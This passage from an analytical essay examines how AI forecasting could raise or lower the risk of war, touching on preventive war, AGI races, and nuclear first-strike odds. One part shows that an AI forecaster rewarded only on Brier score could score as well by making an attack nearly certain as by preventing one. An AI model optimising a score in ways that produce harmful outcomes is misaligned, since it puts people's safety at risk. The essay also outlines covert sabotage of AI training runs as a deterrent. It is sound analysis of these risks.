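chance of striking = 0.05 + b × forecast of the rival's chance

If both sides forecast accurately and react equally strongly, the chance settles at 0.05 / (1 − b).

| b | Where each side's chance settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 50% |

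With b at 0.5, the chance rises from 5% to 7.5%, then to 8.75%, and levels off at 10%, below the 20% threshold. With b at 0.9, it rises from 5% to 9.5%, 13.6% and 17.2%, and passes the threshold at the next step. A state that follows this calculation would attack at that point, so war would come before the chance reached 50%, where it would otherwise level off. If b is 1 or more, the rise never levels off. These conclusions depend on b, which nobody can measure for a real government and which could rise during a crisis.

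Forecasting errors matter more in this model than they would if only one side were forecasting. Suppose b is 0.5 and each side's AI overstates the other's chance of striking by 5 percentage points. The true chance settles at 15% instead of 10%, and the forecasts reach the 20% threshold. The KGB's VRYAN program, which counted Soviet weakness as a sign of danger, could have introduced this kind of bias. Faster systems could also go through several rounds of reaction before the two sides' officials had talked.

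One calm state can keep both below the threshold. If one state has b at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, their chances settle at about 17% and 14%. If the calmer state does not react at all, its chance stays at 5% and its rival's settles at 9.5%.

A forecaster that optimizes only its score can make the danger worse. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score is generally not the honest one. If both states believe a published forecast, b is 0.9 and the threshold is ignored, the only forecast that matches the resulting chance of a strike is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Publishing 0% leads to a 5% chance that a given state strikes, and publishing 100% leads to a 95% chance, but both have an expected score of 0.05.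 An AI system rewarded for a low Brier score would therefore do as well by nearly guaranteeing an attack as by nearly preventing one.

### Feeding a rival false patterns

A rival can mislead a forecasting system by setting a false pattern, as Egypt misled Israeli analysts before the 1973 war. In the two-target game, an attacker could spend months raiding the airfield until the defender's AI predicted with near certainty that the next attack would come there too. If the defender moved its guards to the airfield, the attacker could take the harbour and gain 6. In Payne's simulated crises, a record of restraint similarly led rivals to underestimate the strike that followed.

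The defender can protect itself from deception by guarding the harbour two-thirds of the time, whatever the attacker has done before. It then loses 2 on average against any strategy, but it gives up the chance to exploit a rival who really is predictable. A defender that expects deception has to decide how much of that advantage to give up.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help deception more than detection. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection seemed to be winning, despite decades of American hopes for a complete view of the battlefield. Geist later developed the argument in a book about AI and nuclear war. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a review of that book, describes its "fog-of-war machines", which combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to create illusions.

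*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), another review, gives two reasons why Geist doubts that computers can lift the fog of war. The first is that some data will be false, and working out which reports to ignore takes a theory that the data cannot supply. The second is the amount of computing needed. If each of 30 radar contacts might be a missile launcher or a decoy, there are about a billion possible combinations, and every new contact doubles the number. More sensors rule out some combinations but also add more information to reconcile.

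The computing argument is the weaker of the two. Lin points out that it applies to the worst case, while ordinary battles may be much easier to analyse and an approximate answer may be good enough. Geist's point about countermeasures does not depend on the computing argument. A state hiding its missiles knows them better than its rival does, so it can test decoys and false signals against a simulated attack before using them, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which ones it will face. Several analysts Lin quotes still fear that better sensors and AI will expose mobile missiles and submarines, and they may be right about states that are slow to adapt.

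The effect of fog on the risk of war depends on what it hides. If an attacker can't find its rival's missiles, it can't count on disarming the rival, so striking first looks worse and the critical risk rises. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes Geist's view that AI could help nuclear deterrence hold in this way. But if fog hides whether bombers are taking off for an exercise or for war, it makes false alarms more likely and could push a nervous rival past the threshold.

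### When accurate forecasts reassure

Keeping some secrets from a rival can be dangerous. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay from 1960, argues that military cooperation with a potential enemy can improve a country's own military position. In 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other photograph their territory from the air. Schelling thought the idea unusual because it aimed to let a rival see for itself that no attack was coming. He also suggested that a rich state might pay for improvements to its rival's warning system, since a false alarm there could get the rich state's own people killed.

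AI forecasts could reassure in the same way. Suppose each of two states has a 5% chance of striking, but each believes the other's chance is 25%. If the critical risk is 20%, both would attack. An accurate forecast would stop them if both believed it. But if the true chance were 25% and each had guessed 10%, an accurate forecast would lead both to attack. Accurate forecasts reassure only when the true risk is below the critical level and the states have been overestimating it. Both sides will trust a forecast more readily if it rests on things they can check for themselves, such as fuelled bombers or empty barracks.

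*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies when being predictable helps both sides. In one example, Alice could let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company gain $25,000 each, but the company could have it steal everything. Without a way to check, she keeps her money at home. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do, there is a stable outcome in which she checks five times out of six and the company cheats only 7% of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

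This depends on predicting what the AI will actually do. If the AI randomises and Alice can learn only its odds, the company can make it honest just over 80% of the time, which is barely enough for her to trust it after checking. She would then gain almost nothing from trusting it, too little to make checking worthwhile, so she stays at home again. Kovařík, Hammond and their co-authors found that checking can help again if Alice can trust the AI partly, because the company then has to make the AI more reliable to earn her full trust. States that disarm in stages might benefit for a similar reason, though the model doesn't cover anything as complicated as a treaty.

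Rivals can believe each other and still fight if both want to win. In Payne's games, high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. The 2023 paper also found that when one side's gain is always the other's loss, prediction benefits only the side that predicts, and that prediction can harm both sides when cooperation depends on privacy. Missile submarines fit that last case if peace depends on neither side being able to find the other's. Two rivals could let each other check that their bombers are on the ground while keeping their submarines' positions secret.

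## Do forecasts of lost advantage lead to preventive war?

Two governments can agree on every forecast and still fight if they expect one of them to become much stronger soon. The side that expects to be weaker has a reason to attack while it can still win. Its rival may promise to treat it well later, but nobody can enforce that promise. Better information alone does not solve this commitment problem.

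### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose a declining state and a rising state are dividing something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, the declining state has a 0.7 chance of taking everything in both years and loses 20 from the war, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to it. The rising state can offer all of this year's 100 to keep the peace. By next year, the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.3, and a war over the remaining 100 would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 to it, so the rising state will offer only 10. Waiting is worth at most 110, so the declining state attacks now.

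The declining state would not attack if it could count on getting slightly more than 10 extra next year, and the rising state would gladly promise that. But the rising state would have no reason to keep its promise once it was stronger, and both sides know that.

*War as a Commitment Problem*, by the political scientist Robert Powell (2006), gives a general rule. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one round and the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In his version, war destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake, and the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state fights when

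Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points in a state's chance of winning is enough to cause war. If war would destroy half, no fall is large enough, because that chance cannot drop by more than 100 points. By this rule, a nuclear power would start a preventive war against another only if it believed it could keep the war limited.

Powell finds the same mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks, since a state that keeps negotiating loses power by giving its rival the chance to strike first. Concessions can have a similar effect when the disputed territory is itself a source of strength, as the Golan Heights were in 1967, because a state that gives up the high ground will find the next demand harder to refuse.

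### When a forecast starts a war and when it stops one

Now suppose nobody knows how far power will shift. The declining state's chance of winning is equally likely to fall to 0.3 or only to 0.6. At 0.6, a war next year would be worth 40 to it, so the rising state would have to offer 40. Next year is then worth 25 on average to the declining state, and waiting is worth up to 125, more than the 120 from fighting now. The declining state keeps the peace because it doesn't know how far its chance of winning will fall.

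An accurate forecasting tool changes this, leading to war half the time. If it forecasts 0.6, waiting is worth 140 and the declining state stays at peace. If it forecasts 0.3, waiting is worth 110 and the state attacks.

The tool instead makes an attack less likely when a state already expects a large fall. If the fall to 0.3 is 80% likely, waiting is worth 100 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 116, so a state without the tool always attacks. With the tool, it waits in the 20% of cases where the fall is small.

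| Chance of the large fall | Value of waiting without the tool | Without the tool | With an accurate tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | Peace | War 50% of the time |
| 60% | 122 | Peace | War 60% of the time |
| 70% | 119 | War | War 70% of the time |
| 80% | 116 | War | War 80% of the time |

The effect of better long-range forecasts depends on how pessimistic governments already are. When their pessimism is below the two-thirds threshold, the tool can increase the number of wars but not reduce it, and the reverse is true above the threshold.

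### Shifts that a rival can choose to avoid

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, such as a weapons programme. Unlike the decline discussed so far, these shifts are chosen, and a state can decide against an investment if it expects the investment to lead to war.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.3 if its rival builds a new weapon, but only to 0.6 if it does not. The rival gives up this year's 100 to keep the peace, and a war would reduce its payoff by 20. Next year it gets 60 if it has not built the weapon and 90 if it has built it unnoticed. If the declining state finds out in time and attacks, the rival has a 0.3 chance of winning 200, so it can expect only 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40. A rival that expects to be discovered therefore does better not to build, and there is no war.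 A rival that can hide the programme is tempted to build to get the 90, and because the declining state knows this, it may attack without proof.

Debs and Monteiro find this pattern in their model. Peace holds when investments are perfectly visible, but when they can be hidden, a state may be attacked preventively even if it is not arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the Bush administration justified largely by weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned. Better intelligence would have removed that justification but might not have prevented the war. The administration went ahead even though United Nations inspectors searching Iraq in the months before the invasion were finding very little.

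The same AI system could therefore prevent one war and cause another. If it reliably exposes secret weapons programmes, it gives states a reason not to start them. But a forecast that a neighbour's economy will double in fifteen years might lead a state to attack while it still has the advantage, because the neighbour cannot realistically agree to stop growing.

### How often has fear of decline led to war?

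Germany in 1914 is the best-known case. Its generals expected Russia to finish expanding its army and railways by about 1917, after which Germany could no longer hope to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, telling him that spring that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win. Russia's programme was no secret, but fear of a German attack did not lead Russia to abandon it, contrary to what the model predicts for a visible buildup.

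Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. Jagow was writing after the defeat, and German leaders also hoped that Austria could crush Serbia without a wider war. Nobody can tell whether the generals' forecast was right either, because Russia was collapsing by 1917 and the war had done much to cause the collapse.

Japan's shrinking oil stocks gave its leaders a similar deadline in 1941. American leaders considered preventive war against two nuclear rivals but held back both times. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government might have to consider whether its duty was "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate." Powell treats this as a separate commitment problem, in which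 a state weighs one war against the cost of arming indefinitely. The case for war then depends on how long the rivalry is expected to last, so a credible forecast that the Soviet Union would collapse on its own would have weakened it.

The other rival was China. In 1963 American officials sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. In September 1964, a month before China tested its first bomb, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. A State Department study had forecast that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of attacking.

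Statistical work gives a mixed answer. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), found that between 1941 and 2000 states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. On wars in general, Douglas Lemke found little support in 2003 for the idea that fear of decline causes them, while Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson found in 2015 that larger expected shifts in power made war more likely. The question is hard to test partly because preventive war depends on leaders' expectations of future strength, while the records show how strong states actually became.

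Many states have also lost an advantage without starting a war. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900. In the 1980s the KGB's computer showed Soviet strength falling towards a level considered dangerous, but Soviet leaders let the decline continue without starting a war against the West.

### The reasons given for attacking Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, President Trump said the aim was to remove imminent threats. He named Iran's nuclear programme and long-range missiles that he said could soon reach the United States. Despite the word "imminent", this is mostly an argument for preventive war, because it concerns weapons Iran did not yet have. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that Iran could have a usable intercontinental missile by 2035 if it decided to build one. On that forecast, the United States had years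 to try other ways of dealing with the missile threat.

A few days into the war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a different reason for it. He said that Israel was going to attack, that Iran would respond by hitting American forces, and that striking first would reduce American losses. This is an argument for pre-emption, but the Iranian attack he anticipated would have been a response to Israel's. The United States had some influence over its ally's plans, so the danger was partly preventable.

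Iran was also unusually weak after its war with Israel in 2025 and likely to rebuild, which made an early attack look easier than a later one. Public statements cannot show which reason mattered most, because governments make them partly to persuade. An accurate date for the missiles would have weakened the first argument, but an accurate forecast that Iran would recover would have strengthened the case for attacking early.

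### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can match or outperform people across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all tasks. Some writers expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps by finding its rivals' missile submarines or building a defence that stops their missiles.

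If advanced AI gave one state a decisive advantage, the commitment problem would be extremely severe. Other countries can normally punish a state for breaking a treaty, but Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that they could not punish a state with a decisive advantage, so whether it kept its earlier promises would depend on its goodwill. Most of the disagreement about the risk of war is over how likely a state is to gain such an advantage. Delaney thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain one. A commenter who had spent time on the same question put the chance below 10%, because it is so hard to reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate.

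In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the prospect of a decisive advantage is a reason for the United States not to race for superintelligence. If superintelligence would let America dominate everyone else, China and Russia have good reason to attack before the project is finished. They see only three exceptions: the rivals don't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can win the race themselves. Better forecasting makes all three less likely. It could alert a government that had missed the danger, expose a hidden project, or convince a trailing country that it will lose.

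An attacker would still have to believe that the war would stay small, since under Powell's rule a full nuclear exchange would destroy more than any shift in power could justify. Katzke and Futerman think it might stay small if the attack were a cyber operation or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories.

The most careful assessment of the danger is less alarming. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that push states towards preventive war, including how large and fast leaders expect the shift in power to be, whether an attack would stop it, and what the attack would cost. They work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, a conclusion they kept in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

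They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One likely reason is that a country that is behind has to risk war over a technology nobody has seen working, while a country that has AGI knows what it would be giving up. The country with AGI may also be strong enough to attack more safely. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a reassuring precedent, since the United States let it end without a war.

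Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as what it can do. The newsletter Import AI concluded from this research that people who advise governments face an awkward choice, because explaining how powerful AI might become could itself raise the odds of an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that supports part of this worry. Participants in a simulation advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. An aggressive policy need not mean an attack, but bypassing those procedures could remove a stage at which someone might question the forecast.

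In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) distinguishes two dangers. The first is that no peaceful arrangement is in everyone's interest, as with the state whose chance falls to 0.3. The second is that a good arrangement exists but leaders miss it, perhaps because they misjudge how strong they will be. A state that expects its chance to fall to 0.3 when it will really be 0.6 fights a war it should have avoided. Forecasts can correct this kind of mistake, and keeping leaders ignorant seems to him a fragile way to manage the first danger. He hopes that AI could eventually inspect weapons sites and help negotiate or enforce treaties, which would directly address the commitment problem, but he expects the danger to rise before anyone trusts AI enough for that.

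### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes basing peace on the threat of preventive action, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. They would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as blackmailing insiders to tamper with a model or corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could attack cooling systems or power plants with cyber weapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Burying the data centres would add years and enormous cost, and would not stop hackers or insiders. The paper argues that no state should gamble on such a project, because none would be safe from attack.

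They believe this situation already exists, and propose ways to make it safer. Governments would tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres away from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody sabotages an ordinary commercial service by mistake. AI might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied.

In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the proposal deters a military investment by threatening to attack it, which works when rivals can see the investment. Satellites can find a data centre and help to estimate its computing power. But the proposal depends most on knowing what algorithms are running inside, and Delaney notes that this is far harder to tell, particularly once companies keep their best models to themselves.

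This is close to the critics' main complaint. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND response to the proposal, argues that no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack, so each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and could start a war over an ambiguous sign. It also argues that the threat is hard to believe, because neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Finally, the scheme depends on being ready to attack first, unlike nuclear deterrence, which depended on the ability to retaliate. Mazarr restates these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

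The second objection is strongest against bombing, because covert sabotage needs far fewer targets and a government can carry it out without announcing a war. The missing threshold is a more serious problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state should expect sabotage if any one rival thinks its project too dangerous, so the most frightened government, or the one with the worst forecasting system, would decide when the attacks began.

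Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps rather than a sudden leap, and to help more in some fields than others. Gradual change would matter under Powell's rule. If a fifth of the prize is at risk, a 40-point fall in one round of bargaining causes a war, but two 20-point falls with time to renegotiate between them need not. Mazarr recommends that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, and make their own societies more resilient. Either country could break that promise, as rivals can break any promise. Resilience is more useful because it reduces how much a lagging country stands to lose. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise advise the United States to prepare to withstand whatever comes instead of trying to slow its rivals.

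### Can a published timeline signal a closing window?

Mazarr's case for calm depends on gradual progress, but in November 2026 forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, said that progress had sped up sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that an AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

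Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this under their most aggressive model had been below 4%.

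A foreign government that followed the group's forecasts through 2026 would have seen them move a good deal:

| Month | What the group published |
|---|---|
| February | Progress at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* |
| April | One member's median date for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Dates slightly earlier |
| November | AI that can replace the best researchers likely in 2027 |

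The February figure is from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the April figure from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August figure from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The forecasters were right to change their minds as evidence came in, but a forecast that can move by a year or more in a few months is a poor reason to start a war. It makes sense to wait for the next forecast, though each move to an earlier date leaves less time to do so.

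Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful for judging its conclusions, saying that publishing it could help other developers. The report also noted that three of the forecasting methods gave dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. It appeared two days after the forecast, so news of a possible closing window reached China almost at once, along with the uncertainties. A Chinese official who wanted the missing evidence would have to rely on spies or guesswork, and in Debs and Monteiro's model, hidden progress makes preventive attack tempting.

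A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon does not by itself imply that a state will lose power. Suppose there is a 50% chance of AI that outperforms top experts by 2028, and that such AI would lead at once to superintelligence in only one country. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of giving that country a decisive advantage, which is roughly Delaney's view, the overall chance of a decisive advantage would be 25%. With his commenter's estimate of 10%, it would be 5%. Both are too low to prompt an attack in the running example, where a state attacks only when the chance of a large fall in its power is above two-thirds. Real governments have different payoffs, but the calculation shows that beliefs about how AI affects military power can matter more than the date it arrives.

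There is no public evidence that any government has treated these forecasts as a reason to attack. Before the November update, Mazarr wrote that most reports on Chinese official thinking described a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

The November forecast also gives China a reason to wait. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself, in which case an American lead might not last. That possibility makes an attack less attractive to China, but it gives the United States more reason to fear losing a monopoly, the situation in which Burdette and Demelash consider preventive attack relatively more likely. The forecasters propose that the whole industry pause and that governments then reach an international agreement. If governments took that advice,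 the forecast would help prevent the outcome it predicts.

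## Does foresight help attackers or defenders more?

A state may attack a neighbour if it forecasts that the neighbour is overtaking it, and forecasting that attack may help the neighbour survive. If AI improves both forecasts equally, the effect depends on which side can do more with the improvement. Military theorists have long asked a similar question about weapons. They call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance.

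### What the balance means for knowledge

The offense-defense balance is commonly measured by how much an attacker must spend to win, relative to what the defender has spent. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, stress that each balance applies to a particular aim, kind of attack and set of actors. For example, seizing an island may be hard while hacking a power grid is easy.

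In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* complicates this with a model in which states are worst off when attack is neither very easy nor very hard, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are large. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and less destructive, though even a short war could be devastating if it were nuclear.

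*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applies the idea to how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers compared with defenders. The balance depends largely on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and whether defenders have an easy remedy. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because programmers can write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. But in 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

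Forecasts also vary in which side they help. Suppose both sides' AI systems predict that half of an island's missile batteries will be under repair in the third week of March. The defender can easily spread the repairs over the spring, so this forecast helps the defence. If the systems predict instead that the island's ally will have no ships nearby until summer, the defender may be unable to do anything about it, in which case the forecast helps the attacker. Foresight as a whole would be defence-dominant if equally good tools helped those preventing harm more than those causing it, and symmetric if they helped both equally.

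### The advantages on each side

Forecasting can help defenders by warning them of an attack, which can deprive the attacker of surprise. An attacker also has to be right about more things. Suppose a landing succeeds only if six independent predictions are right, such as that the seas will be calm and an ally will stay away, and each has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all six are right is only about 53%, and the defender may need to make just one of them wrong to stop the landing.

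The defender's advantage shrinks as forecasting improves, because the attacker needs more predictions to be right and so gains more from better ones. If each of the attacker's six predictions has a 95% chance of holding, all six hold 74% of the time. The defender's own forecasts help it here only if it acts on them. For example, if its AI shows which prediction matters most, and the defender cuts that prediction's chance of holding to 50%, the chance that all six hold falls to 39%.

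Another argument for defence is that most governments want to avoid catastrophe and will use forecasting tools to do so. But a few aggressive governments can outweigh the rest. Suppose 48 cautious governments each have a 0.2% chance a year of blundering into a war, and two aggressive governments each have a 2% chance of starting one. That would mean about 14 wars a century. If a new tool halves the cautious governments' risk and triples the aggressive ones', the total rises to about 17.

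The attacker's main advantage is choosing the time and place, while the defender has to be ready everywhere and every week. The attacker also knows its own plan, so it can simulate one troop landing a thousand times, while the defender has to simulate every landing it can imagine. The attacker can also test plans in secret and drop the bad ones, so the attacks a defender faces are mostly those that did well in simulation.

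Defensive tools can also help attackers directly. Shevlane and Dafoe note that knowing a detection system's design can help someone evade it. If a company sold the same warning system to many governments, an aggressive buyer could test plans on its own copy until it found one that raised no alarm.

### Attack first, defence later

The balance may shift as both sides' forecasting tools keep improving. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied what happens when two rivals increase their investments together. In their model of an invasion, the defender spreads its army evenly along a border because it does not know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates its army at a few points.

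Suppose the border has ten crossing points, at most 10,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. With equal armies, the model gives these results:

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
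| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attacker can at first push more soldiers through weak points. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover every point, no attackers get through. Searching for software flaws follows the same pattern. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 20 at random, the attacker has on average 16 that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has on average 25, but if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

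Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a point can hold it. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Third, until then, the attacker can exploit the gaps. Fourth, an attack achieves something if it breaks through at even one point, and fails if it breaks through at none. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and interfere with each other when there are too many. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, then on average two of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors, and 20 of 100 get past 100.

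In forecasting, each possible plan of attack is like a point on the border. Better AI helps an attacker find plans that the defender has overlooked, so the early phase that favours attack probably applies. The later phase, which favours defence, is less certain because the defender has to prepare for nearly every plan as well as foresee it. AI may soon make it easy to produce a long list of plans, but preparing for them still takes soldiers, money and the consent of allies. A small state may also be unable to stop a much stronger neighbour even when it has fully prepared for the plan being used. Forecasting could therefore keep favouring attackers against states that can foresee more dangers than they can prepare for or withstand.

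Other features of forecasting favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender gains when both sides tend to discover the same things, which is likely if rivals use similar AI models. Their border model also assumes that the defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, but a forecast might reveal this. With 20,000 soldiers on each side, a defender who knew the two points the attacker had chosen could stop the attack with half its army. The attacker could respond by choosing its points at random, but it cannot easily hide every preparation.

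Garfinkel and Dafoe warn in a later article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), that predictions about the balance have often failed. Before the First World War, most analysts did not see how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence. The historical record is also hard to interpret. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, suggests that new technology seldom shifts the balance much. Death rates in war do lack a clear long-run trend, but *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that they do not measure the balance. For example, if conquest is easy enough, victims may surrender and few people die.

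### Could a first strike destroy every nuclear weapon?

Nuclear forces are the hardest test of whether better foresight can favour attack, because an attacker that misses even a few weapons may lose several cities. Suppose a state has 200 nuclear weapons and its rival can find and destroy each one with 99% probability, independently of the others. On average, two weapons would survive, and the chance that none would is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

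*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would be worth the gamble. If π is the chance of complete success, D the loss from retaliation and I the cost of the attack itself, the prize must be worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

The table leaves out I, which is small compared with the loss of cities.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that none of 200 survives | Prize needed, as a multiple of the loss |
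|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 6.5 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.22 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 |

An attacker with a 99% success rate against each weapon has only a 13% chance of complete success, so a strike would be worthwhile only for a prize at least six and a half times as large as the loss of its own cities. It is hard to think of such a prize. But raising that rate by less than one percentage point increases the chance of complete success to 82%. Deterrence could therefore look secure for years, then weaken quickly as the rate approaches 100%.

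The attacker would still have to know which row of the table applied to it, and no state can rehearse on its rival's real weapons. To be confident that its success rate was above 99%, it would need roughly 300 realistic trials without a failure, because with a true rate of 99% it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through that many.

The weapons' chances of survival may not be independent either. One good deception might hide a whole group of them, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If all the weapons survived or were destroyed together, an attacker with the same 99% average would have a 99% chance of destroying them all, which is higher than if their chances were independent, but a 1% chance of facing the whole arsenal.

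### Why deterrence probably endures

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would need to be nearly certain of disabling submarines, mobile launchers and buried silos all at once, using methods it had never fully tested. Even testing a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of a war.

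The defender also has time to react, and many of its options are cheap, such as building decoys, covering roads with netting or moving its launchers more often. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's. Killing the defender's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a response if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system designed to retaliate automatically. According to the podcast's summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a Russian or Chinese arsenal could do the United States enormous harm even if only 5% of it survived.

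Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that a leader would order such an attack, and they too cite American restraint during the early nuclear monopoly. But the American arsenal was small in those years and could not have disarmed or defeated a country as large as the Soviet Union in an hour.

Foresight could still help attackers in some cases. Some strategists, and long-standing American policy, treat losing two cities as very different from losing 20, so the chance to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal could tempt a leader to strike, even without certainty of destroying all of it. One side may also fall behind for a time. At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines much better than people commonly realise, though never well enough for a disarming strike. A lead in AI could be harder to notice than new ships or sensors, because a state could gain it by analysing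 data it already collects.

### What a large lead in AI could change

The strongest reply comes from Pimpale (2026), who argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a first strike has been out of reach mainly because the systems it requires cost too much, and that AI could make them affordable for the leading state alone. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, a state that wants to retaliate can afford to build more missiles than its rival can stop. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the attacker would have the advantage.

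That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale himself forecasts roughly a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would cut the interceptor's cost to $1 million and only make the two sides equal. Decoys cost less than real warheads, so they would still favour the retaliating state. His argument is more worrying if the leader's costs keep falling and its rival cannot copy the technology.

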